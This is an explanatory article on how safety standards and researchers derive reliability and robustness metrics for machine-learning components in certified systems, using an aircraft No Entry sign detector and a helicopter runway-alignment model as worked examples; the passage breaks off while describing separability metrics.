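# How safety standards select reliability metrics and verification methods for machine learning

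## What certification asks of a machine learning component

Certification is an authority's confirmation, given directly or through an assessor it accepts, that a product meets the rules for its kind. In civil aviation the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. A machine learning component is a trained model and the hardware, software and pre- and post-processing it needs to run. Applicants usually submit it as part of a larger product, such as an aircraft or a piece of avionics, and must supply evidence that the component will do its job safely. For a component that learned its behaviour from examples, much of that evidence consists of measurements, so someone has to decide what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough.

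*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, describes how responsibility for certification differs between these industries. No authority certifies individual pieces of car equipment, but a new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms when it goes on sale. Manufacturers voluntarily adopt standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. On European railways, an independent expert examines the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) and can ask for more evidence.

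According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the FAA generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, more often comes in near the end. An aircraft supplier can therefore agree on metrics with the regulator before running the tests, whereas a carmaker is more likely to choose them alone and defend them afterwards.

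### Regulations, standards and guidance

A regulation is law. A standard is a technical text that a committee agrees on and companies follow by choice. Guidance explains how to satisfy a regulation or a standard. EASA's *FAQ n.19117* describes how European aviation divides these categories further.

| Document | Who adopts it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
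| Implementing rule | European Commission | Binding |
| Certification specification | EASA | Non-binding until it enters the certification basis agreed with an applicant |
| Acceptable means of compliance | EASA | Non-binding, but following it creates a presumption of compliance |
| Guidance material | EASA | Non-binding explanation |
| Industry standard | A committee of a standards body | Voluntary; gains regulatory weight when an authority recognises it |

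The non-binding documents still constrain applicants. DO-178C, the aviation software standard of the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is not law. The FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules for software, in the advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow every part that applies. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant may propose an alternative, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and EASA must approve it for that product. A company with a neural network may therefore offer different evidence, but it must show that the evidence is as good.

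Standards take years to write, and an applicant can rely less on an early draft than on a finished text. At ISO and IEC, the international bodies that jointly write many cross-industry AI standards, members first vote on a proposal. If it passes, experts prepare a working draft, the committee comments on a committee draft, and national standards bodies vote on a draft international standard before publication. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), whose third part covers statistical methods, had reached the draft international standard stage in December 2025. Its cover still carries a warning that the text may change without notice and may not be called an International Standard.

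ISO/IEC has a newer project on measuring reliability. Its working group circulated an outline, *Information Technology – Artificial Intelligence – Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), in August 2024. ISO/IEC opened the ballot on the project that November and still listed it as a working draft in May 2026.

The reliability project is due to become a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is not yet mature enough for a full standard. A technical specification can contain requirements. For example, one part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* gives requirements and guidance on applying existing software-testing standards to AI. A technical report contains only information, so an assessor cannot check conformity against it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report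 that describes risk factors and available methods. Neither kind of document is binding unless a regulator or a contract makes it so.

Aviation's own standard for machine learning is also unfinished. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) records that in August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the text as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

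### Why checking the code says little about a trained network

Most current standards rely on what Delseny and colleagues call process-based certification, in which completing a prescribed development process serves as the assurance that the product complies. As part of this process, software developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to its requirements. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests execute. A line that no test reaches suggests a missing test or code that implements no requirement.

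Structural coverage is not a meaningful measure for a neural network because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes some part in every computation, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. One photograph of an empty runway could give full coverage of an obstacle detector without showing whether it can detect an obstacle. Tracing requirements also fails, because the network's answers depend on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and no engineer can point to the weights that implement "detect vehicles on the runway".

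Once developers freeze the weights of the networks that aviation authorities are now considering, each network computes a fixed function, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. Non-determinism therefore doesn't seem to explain why these networks are hard to certify, although *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a trained network violates DO-178C's assumption that the same input gives the same output. The paper argues more convincingly that no requirements document specifies the weights, so even a perfectly repeatable network may do something that nobody asked for.

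The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples, which takes the place of a written specification. This set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. They cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Testing it on pictures of bears without snow would have exposed the fault, but reviewing its source code would not. They also say that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, cover only narrow kinds of change to the input and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

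The Kalman filter, which aircraft use to estimate position from noisy measurements, is a partial precedent. It also depends on empirical data, so checking that the code implements it correctly is not enough. Delseny and colleagues note that aviation handles this with a standard for that one function, DO-229, which gives detailed recommendations on the type and number of tests. The people who wrote it could draw on precise statistical knowledge of satellite errors and the ionosphere. Applying the same solution to machine learning would require a separate standard for every function, and few learned functions operate in an environment that is understood so well.

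Conventional assurance still has a role. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers, then move it to a small embedded processor, where ordinary software and hardware checks can still catch faults in the program that runs it. How far these checks suffice depends on the assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be based on how severe a failure would be. In aviation, the levels run from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic); other sectors have their own scales. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that conventional processes have been compatible with machine learning up to level C in selected applications, including a classifier of runway signs, but that standard verification is insufficient above that level. Authorities may also set a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event.

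### Two meanings of reliability

Standards bodies use the word "reliability" in two senses. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the older engineering sense, which, unlike the ISO/IEC definition, includes a time interval: the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" (quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University).

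A component can meet the definition of reliability as consistent, intended behaviour but fail the one based on the probability of running for a set time without failure. Suppose a camera system must classify 99.9 per cent of frames correctly, and it achieves 99.99 per cent in every month, city and kind of weather for which it was built. Its behaviour is consistent and as intended. But at ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour and averages 3.6 errors. If every wrong frame counts as a failure and errors occur independently, its chance of completing an hour without failure is 0.9999^36,000, or about 2.7 per cent. That chance would be much higher if the vehicle acted only on a majority of several frames, because a single wrong frame would then do no harm and would not count as a failure.

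The 2024 ISO/IEC outline includes both senses of reliability. It repeats the vocabulary's definition, then adds a "reliability level" that measures failure-free operation over a specified period. It says that testing compares outputs with expected outputs, whereas a reliability assessment uses test results and failure logs to estimate how long the system will run without failing. Its example is a rule engine in a banking product that had passed extensive system and user testing, yet its probability of running for one hour without failure was 10⁻⁸. When the developers modelled what it would take to run for 24 hours without failure with a probability of 85 per cent, they found 45 more potential failures.

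The first of those numbers is hard to believe. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), so a probability of 10⁻⁸ over one hour implies about 18 failures an hour, which extensive testing should have caught. The target corresponds to roughly one failure every 148 hours. Deriving that rate from a percentage of correct outputs also requires knowing how often inputs arrive.

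### Robustness and the conditions of use

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions change. Delseny and colleagues distinguish local robustness, giving equivalent responses to similar inputs, from global robustness, performing the intended function even when inputs are abnormal or unknown. ISO and IEC documents differ on whether robustness is part of reliability. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, lists it as a sub-characteristic of reliability, while the 2024 outline states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is robust. An applicant who promises "reliability" may therefore need to provide evidence about fog and sensor noise under one document but not the other.

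Either property is meaningful only under stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. ISO/IEC's draft on robustness gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, where a poor microphone is a difficulty within the domain but an Austrian speaker is outside it. The operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs, also matters. If the recogniser performs differently on men and women, and its makers tested it on equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy can change when 80 per cent of the speakers are men, even though no kind of input is new.

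Evidence on one aspect of reliability may say little about another. In work that CSET funded, researchers at Stanford tested more than 500 image classifiers on animal species, cancer images and satellite pictures of land use. They used five metrics:

- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
- the ability to flag data of an unfamiliar kind
- how well stated confidence matched actual results
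- resistance to deliberately altered images

Almost all the training changes tested in the study improved only one metric at a time. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a related task. The study covered only image classification, but its results are a good reason not to measure overall reliability with a single metric.

### Metrics, methods and thresholds

A metric is a quantity computed from a component's behaviour, a verification method is a procedure that produces evidence on whether a requirement is met, and a threshold is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. For a pedestrian detector, the metric might be the share of pedestrians it misses in fog, the method a test on 10,000 labelled foggy images, and the threshold 1 per cent. The team could change the method, for example by using simulated fog, and keep the same metric. Lowering the threshold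 to 0.5 per cent could make a passing component fail, even with the same metric and method. The ISO/IEC robustness draft requires developers to set and justify the threshold before the assessment, which stops them from fitting it to the result.

Three practical criteria narrow the choice of metrics and methods, but standards committees seldom present them as a checklist, so readers often have to infer them from what a document recommends. The robustness draft, for instance, includes remarks on which methods need labelled data and on the computing overhead of one technique, but gives no procedure for choosing between methods on those grounds.

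- **Information available:** a method is usable only if the assessor can obtain what it needs, and formal verification needs the network's structure, which *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats as an insurmountable barrier for proprietary models.
- **Computing cost of verification:** exact proofs about neural networks are an NP-complete problem, meaning that every known algorithm can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.
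- **Execution time in operation:** a check that runs beside the model must finish before the system has to act, which is difficult for Monte Carlo dropout, a technique that estimates uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input with different neurons switched off.

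## Deriving a metric from a safety objective

The safety objective of the system around a component determines which of the component's many measurable properties matter. Information, computing load and execution time can only narrow the list of metrics that are relevant to safety. In aviation, the objective is often a quantitative safety objective, which caps the probability of an event, usually per flight hour. The cap is lower for worse events. For a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, it is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

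Engineers divide a safety objective among the parts of a system and check that the parts' combined failures stay within it. In conventional aircraft systems, they do this only for hardware. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that an applicant could supply for a learned component, but does not specify how much is enough for a given severity. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a method for turning the objective into limits on a neural network's metrics.

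### The sign detector and its share of the objective

Pai's example is a braking aid for taxiing aircraft, which Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had analysed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a No Entry sign. Post-processing software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 consecutive images. A controller then alerts the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

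The number 12 comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The system must detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to produce its 12 results, at roughly ten images a second.

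Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the alert as minor because the pilot is still the main safeguard. The pilot watches for signs and slows down near restricted areas, and the alert helps only when something has distracted the crew. The safety objective is therefore at most 10⁻³ alert failures per flight hour.

Pai then distinguishes two reasons an alert may not be given. Equipment can break down, making the alert unavailable, or the network can miss the sign even though every part is working. Pai argues that the earlier study wrongly treated the second case as an instance of the first. Hardware failure rates cover only breakdowns, so the learned component needs a separate budget for errors it makes while in working order.

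That budget is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which Pai keeps from the earlier study's fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. Pai assumes that a flight lasts four hours and passes two No Entry signs, and halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai gives this result sometimes per flight and sometimes per taxi operation. The units are consistent if the component's share is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the objective for the alert. Over four hours, that is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. In the calculations below, 2 × 10⁻⁴ is the highest acceptable probability of missing one sign.

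### From failure probability to a miss rate per image

Because a network with frozen weights is a fixed function, it doesn't fail at random as a worn bearing does. Pai places the randomness in the inputs. Let f be the network, and let Pr(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use. The indicator 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is then

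Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

The failure probability is the share of wrong answers over an endless run of inputs in which each kind of input appears as often as it does in operation. Suppose a detector misses every sign against a low sun and finds all the others. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of the images with signs, the failure probability is 1 per cent. At an airport where it accounts for 5 per cent, the same network has a failure probability of 5 per cent. The failure probability depends on both the network and its operational profile, so an applicant who doesn't know the profile cannot calculate it.

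Pai proves that this quantity equals the network's generalisation error, which is its expected error on unseen data when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. In the example, the only possible error on an image that contains a sign is a miss. The share of misses on a representative test set, called the false negative rate, therefore estimates the failure probability per image.

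The next step links single images to the sign. If the post-processing requires 6 detections out of 12, it fails to confirm the sign when the network misses 7 or more. Assume that each image has the same miss probability p and that the images fail independently. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. With p = 0.2 the total is 3.9 × 10⁻³, almost 20 times the limit. The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124, which is the highest miss rate that the objective allows under this rule.

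Pai turns these results into requirements at several levels. The main ones are:

| What the requirement covers | Metric | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole component | Chance of not confirming a sign that is present | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Post-processing | Detections that confirm a sign | At least 6 of 12 |
| Network on unseen images | Generalisation error | At most 0.124 |
| Network in testing | False negative rate | At most 0.1 |
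| Network over one set of 12 images | Tolerable miss ratio | At most 0.187 |

The gap between 0.1 in testing and 0.124 in use allows for the network doing worse on new images than on the test set. Pai also uses this gap to set the size of the test set. The tolerable miss ratio is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12: (1.2 + 1.04) / 12 = 0.187. This ratio works poorly as a pass mark for individual sets of 12 images. A network that meets the 0.1 miss rate exactly will exceed the ratio, by missing three or more images, in about 11 per cent of sets, and nearly all of those sets still confirm the sign.

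The confirmation threshold is also a choice. Reading from a graph, Pai finds that workable combinations range from a threshold of seven with a miss rate of about 0.087 to a threshold of five with a miss rate of about 0.177. Solving the formula numerically gives slightly lower maximum miss rates of 0.083 and 0.173. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and chosen a threshold of five with a miss rate of up to 0.19. In the binomial formula, their combination gives 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

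A low threshold allows for a weaker network but makes false alerts more likely, since it takes fewer mistaken detections to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai's calculation does not include this risk. It assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other object that could pass for a No Entry sign, and it considers only scenes that contain a sign. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for false detections.

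### When consecutive images fail together

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses on different images are independent. If the failure were major instead of minor, the cap would be 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the component's share, reduced in proportion, would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign. The formula would then allow a per-image miss rate of about 0.06 instead of 0.124. An objective a hundred times stricter would reduce the allowed miss rate only by about half, because seven independent misses among 12 images are so unlikely.

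The second part of *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2021), by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes two kinds of error that behave differently over time. Some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct them. These are little help in predicting whether the next image will also produce an error. Others arise in conditions that are intrinsically hard or that the training data covered thinly. Because images a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, an error of this second kind makes another on the next image more likely, so these errors tend to occur in runs.

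The table shows how such runs affect the 6-of-12 rule. Every detector in it misses 10 per cent of images on average, so they all have a recall of 0.9.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| In pairs of consecutive images | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 times |
| In groups of three consecutive images | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 18 times |
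| In all 12 images on one approach in 100, otherwise independently | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| In all 12 images or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

Even pairs violate the objective. In the fourth case, the detector cannot detect the sign on a small share of approaches, perhaps because of glare or dirt on the sign. Such approaches would have to be rarer than one in 5,000 to stay within the limit, however well the detector performed on the rest.

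Pai concedes that the images are not independent and gives two reasons for keeping the model. First, the binomial formula is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the component on realistic data, in which the images are correlated, and may not use the formula to do so. Second, the network's real behaviour is systematic, and random behaviour lies between always being right and always being wrong. Pai concludes that, because random behaviour that satisfies the requirements meets the objective, any systematic behaviour that satisfies them will meet it too.

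The argument about random behaviour establishes little on its own. A detector whose misses come in runs also lies between the ideal and the worst case, and the table shows that it can meet the per-image limit while exceeding the objective many times over. Pai's conclusion holds because the requirements include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. An applicant who verifies that limit on real approaches checks the objective directly, whatever the pattern of misses.

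In this example, the safety metric should therefore be the share of signs that the component fails to confirm. The per-image miss rate is a useful design target, because developers can measure it early and a network that misses the sign in half its images is not good enough. But a per-image recall above 0.9 is weak evidence that the component meets its safety objective. The drawback of the per-sign metric is that showing a failure happens less than twice in 10,000 approaches takes many more recorded approaches than a per-image test does.

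### Why common metrics need translating

Developers usually judge classifiers by precision, recall and F1. Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds, precision is the share of its detections that are real signs, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. None of these metrics includes time or the number of encounters. To compare them with a probability per flight hour, developers first need to work out how often inputs arrive and how many errors cause a failure.

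Recall is the metric closest to the safety objective because it is one minus the miss rate per image. However, whether the system misses a sign also depends on how it combines images, for example by requiring a detection in at least 6 of 12. Under that rule, if misses are independent across images, lowering recall from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the misses per image but makes a missed sign 78 times as likely.

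Precision concerns the opposite failure, an alert when there is no sign, and it also changes with the share of images that contain a sign. A network that finds 90 per cent of signs and reports a sign in 1 per cent of images that have none has a precision of 99 per cent if half the test images contain a sign. If only 1 per cent do, which is probably nearer to a real taxiing run, its precision is 48 per cent.

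F1 combines missed alerts and false alerts in one figure, although the two may differ in severity and so have different objectives. A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9 has the same F1, 0.85, as one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. Under the 6-of-12 rule with independent images, however, the first detector misses about one sign in 20,000, while the second misses one in 256.

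Models that output a quantity rather than a category have a similar problem with mean absolute error, the average distance between the output and the true value. A position estimate that is always one metre off has the same mean absolute error as one that is exact 99 times in 100 and 100 metres off the other time, but only the second might put an aircraft off the runway. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) rejects aggregate metrics as safety requirements because a model can perform well on average and dangerously badly in particular conditions.

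### The objection from software standards

Pai's method assigns a failure probability to something that is largely software, which is a step the aviation standards for software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid. They rely instead on assurance levels, and therefore on how rigorously developers find and correct their errors. As Pai acknowledges, the recommended practice for fault trees also allows only hardware failures with known rates.

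Hardware wears out or breaks at rates that engineers can measure across many copies of a part. A programming error is present in every copy from the start and has the same effect each time the triggering input occurs. Developers remove the errors they find, so any failure rate for the finished program would have to describe errors that nobody has found yet.

Pai replies that a trained network is also deterministic, but its inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so its wrong answers do too. This is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary software, where a fault also causes failures on a fixed set of inputs. Pai has shown that a failure probability is meaningful for a learned function, but not why learned functions should be treated differently from ordinary software.

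A better reason is that developers expect a learned function to be wrong sometimes even when they have done everything properly. A sign detector that misses one image in ten may be a success. Its errors are frequent enough to measure, and developers cannot correct them one at a time as they would faulty lines of code. Following a rigorous process does not by itself show whether the remaining error rate is 1 or 20 per cent, and in the braking aid that difference determines whether the alert works. Pai therefore expects learned components to receive both an assurance level and a quantitative objective.

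The European regulator EASA takes a similar position in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which asks that metrics conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode whenever the safety assessment is quantitative. In its example, which runs in the opposite direction from Pai's, the applicant starts with the model's failure modes and metrics, converts the metrics into probabilities, adds a margin for unseen data and works out how post-processing changes the result. The applicant also looks for conditions in which errors are unusually large. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, responds to EASA's request by linking the metrics of a two-class classifier to its failure mode.

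The dispute isn't over, however. A footnote in the concept paper describes relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis as "challenging" and in need of further investigation, citing the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. A 2026 EASA discussion paper still lists a clear link to the safety assessment among the evidence AI assurance should provide.

The objection still partly holds because the probability is only as accurate as the input distribution used to calculate it. If an airline starts flying to airports with older signs or more fog, the miss rate can change even if the network doesn't. Pai's answer is to describe the operational design domain carefully and to state the failure probability only for a period over which the inputs should stay stable. A hardware failure rate also depends on conditions such as heat and vibration, but engineers can list those conditions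 more easily than everything that might change an image.

### A derivation for continuous outputs

The sign detector's answers are either hits or misses. A regression model outputs a quantity, such as a position, and is almost never exactly right, so someone must first decide how large an error counts as a failure. Dalla Corte, in a master's thesis carried out with the helicopter division of Leonardo, proposes a metric called the exceedance rate. It is the share of test samples on which the absolute error is larger than a safety threshold τ:

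exceedance rate = (number of samples with |error| > τ) / (number of samples).

The thesis applies it to a system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. The model predicts how latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, and post-processing turns the prediction into a correction towards the centreline. The error threshold comes from an existing navigation rule, which allows 0.3 nautical miles on approach. Latitude and longitude errors can combine along a diagonal, so Dalla Corte divides this limit by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles. This is about 0.0033 degrees of latitude, and the thesis applies the same limit to longitude. The link to safety is clear at this step because a larger error breaks a limit that aviation already uses.

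The permitted rate of such errors has a weaker basis. If the worst effect of a misleading output is minor, the exceedance rate over the whole test set may be at most 10 per cent, minus a margin ε for unseen data. If the worst effect is major, as in the runway example, the limit is 5 per cent minus ε. Dalla Corte does not calculate these limits from a probability per flight hour, but describes them as ambitious yet achievable with a well-run training process, and expects monitors and fallback functions to provide further protection.

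The thesis sets 10⁻⁵ per hour as the limit for random hardware failures with a major effect. Suppose the model produces one output a second and exceeds the threshold on 5 per cent of them, which makes 180 exceedances an hour. If a single exceedance caused the failure, a failure within the hour would be practically certain. If the failure required five exceedances in a row and the errors were independent, its probability would still be about 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the hardware limit.

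Dalla Corte gives formulas for this kind of conversion, covering a single exceedance, several in a row, and a minimum number within a time window. The last uses the same binomial reasoning as Pai's rule. The thesis leaves the formulas outside its main framework, as future work, because they assume independent errors and rely on engineering judgement about what counts as a failure. Dalla Corte also questions whether hardware limits are the right target for a learned function.

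The thesis, however, goes further than Pai on clustering. It requires the applicant to divide the operational design domain into bins, for example by light and visibility, before choosing a model. The applicant then identifies the worst bins and checks each against a separate limit, 15 per cent for minor effects and 7.5 per cent for major ones. In an illustrative example with camera images, the exceedance rate is 0.3 per cent by day in good visibility and 4.8 per cent at night in visibility below one kilometre. The rate over all samples is 0.8 per cent, which understates the rate in the worst conditions by a factor of six. If a bin exceeds its limit, the applicant must retrain the model or remove those conditions from the domain.

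The limits for bins are looser than the overall limits, which Dalla Corte justifies by the short time an aircraft spends in each bin's conditions. That is reasonable for an average over all flights, but a pilot who lands on a foggy night is exposed to the higher rate for the whole approach. Similarly, calculating the sign detector's share of missed signs separately for glare, rain and darkness would reveal runs of misses that a per-image average hides.

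## The candidate reliability and robustness metrics

Pai started from a safety objective and arrived at one metric, the share of signs that a component fails to confirm. Standards committees have instead listed metrics that an assessor could use. The draft robustness standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, lists statistical measures for neural networks, and the reliability project, ISO/IEC TS 25570, is meant to cover failures over time. Neither text explains how to connect its metrics to a safety objective, and some metrics are much easier to connect than others.

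### Five families of robustness metrics

ISO (2025) divides the robustness metrics into five families. According to the ISO project record, voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO still lists the standard as under development. The rules below come from the December 2025 text.

| Family | Quantity | Property | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Fall in accuracy, or another performance metric, between normal and altered conditions | Maintained performance, especially outside the intended domain | Pass if the drop is below a threshold |
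| Targeted perturbation | Share of tests that fail after a chosen change to the input | Stability, sensitivity or reachability | Pass if the share is below a threshold |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Stability or sensitivity | Compare models only |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a random change violates a robustness property | Local robustness | Pass if the probability is below a critical value |
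| Curvature | How sharply the network's outputs bend | Simplicity of the outputs, as a sign of robustness | Compare models only |

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a given way. Sensitivity allows the output to change, but only within set limits. Reachability concerns whether a network that controls something can, through a series of decisions, lead to a particular state, such as an aircraft being off the taxiway.

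The three pass-or-fail rules are requirements, which ISO words with "shall". Under the draft, assessors "should" use the separability and curvature methods to compare models, not in isolation as an absolute assessment. That wording marks a recommendation, so an applicant who used a separability score as a pass mark would go against the committee's advice without breaching a requirement.

Developers normally set and justify the thresholds at inception, before they design the network. Otherwise, they must set them during development, taking into account a baseline measurement of performance. Setting them this late makes it easier to fit the threshold to the result, because a team that already knows its network loses six points in fog can choose a limit of seven. After deployment, the operator must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check whether the network's performance on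 them meets the same thresholds.

### Performance drops and targeted tests

To find a performance drop, an assessor computes the same metric twice:

drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in altered conditions.

The altered data might contain sensor noise, an unfamiliar accent or electrical interference in a heart trace. If a sign detector finds 95 per cent of signs in clear images and 88 per cent in fog, the drop is 7 percentage points, which is within a limit of 10. Where possible, the assessor must test each perturbation separately, and must also test meaningful combinations, such as fog at dusk.

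ISO requires developers to base the threshold on the task, the conditions of use and good practice, but does not say how to calculate it, though this can be done for Pai's braking aid. Under the 6-of-12 rule with independent misses, a detector that misses 5 per cent of images fails to confirm a sign about once in two million approaches. If it misses 12 per cent, the chance of failure is 330 times as high, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, but still within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If it misses 15 per cent, which a 10-point threshold would allow, the chance is 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the limit. This applicant would need a threshold of about 7.4 points to meet the limit on foggy approaches.

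A performance drop can also hide changes that cancel out. If fog turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Because the rule depends only on the difference, a detector that finds 60 per cent of signs in clear weather and 59 per cent in fog passes easily.

Targeted tests avoid the first problem by examining each input separately. The assessor makes a well-understood change to an input, specifies how the output should respond, and counts the cases that respond differently:

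failure rate = failed tests ÷ all tests.

ISO takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. To test stability, the assessor swaps two neighbouring letters in a sentence and checks that the classification stays the same. To test sensitivity, the assessor adds a positive phrase to a review and checks that the model's confidence that the review is positive does not fall by more than a set amount. Neither test needs labelled data, because the assessor compares the model's outputs with each other.

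Suppose an assessor adds typing errors to 1,000 reviews and the classifier changes its answer on 38 of them. The failure rate is 3.8 per cent, which passes a threshold of 5 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent, so the true rate could be above the threshold. The draft's rule requires no margin for this sampling error.

A stable answer can be wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which would pass any stability test. For reliability, the paper therefore uses a stricter property called astuteness, which requires the outputs in a region to match the true label, not just each other.

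To test reachability, the assessor runs sequences of inputs in which each decision affects the network's next input. ISO recommends these statistical tests only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the assessor can run enough sequences to cover it. Networks respond non-linearly, so a few unusual sequences may lead to the dangerous state, and it is hard to estimate the probability that the tests missed them.

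ISO treats deliberately crafted inputs, called adversarial examples, as part of robustness within the intended domain. It measures resistance to them by the misclassification rate under a perturbation of fixed maximum size. The fast gradient sign method, for example, creates the perturbation by shifting every input value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps and usually finds more failures. An assessor has to report the attack along with the rate, because a network that fails on 2 per cent of inputs under a weak attack may fail on far more under a strong one.

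### The probability of a violation

Targeted tests need a perturbation that someone has already identified and modelled. In statistical reliability engineering, the assessor instead explores the inputs around a given one and estimates how often the network violates a robustness property. If x₀ is the original input and x is a random variation of it, the quantity for stability is

p = Pr(the network's answer on x differs from its answer on x₀).

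Suppose the assessor generates 100,000 noisy versions of one image and the network changes its answer on three. The estimated probability of a change is 3 × 10⁻⁵, with an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the critical probability is 10⁻⁴, the network is robust around that image. Estimating the probability of much rarer violations requires sampling methods that search for them deliberately.

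A formal proof can establish that a region contains no violations, which sampling cannot do. But when a proof attempt finds a counterexample, the assessor learns only that a violation exists, not whether violations occur for one input in ten or one in a billion. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the probability of a violation because every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that violations are rarer than the acceptable level. This is a good argument for noise and weather, but it is weaker for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can search for a bad input however rare it is.

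The estimate also depends on how the assessor generates the variations. A network might withstand random noise in every pixel but fail when a water droplet blurs one corner of the image, and p does not reflect that failure if the sample contains no droplets. ISO places two measures of a model's uncertainty, Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, in the same family, although neither directly gives the violation probability that the decision rule requires.

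### Metrics that only compare models

A separability metric estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the network's decision. The name comes from research linking robustness to the distance between classes in the data. If No Entry signs look very different from all other signs, a network can leave a wide margin between the two groups.

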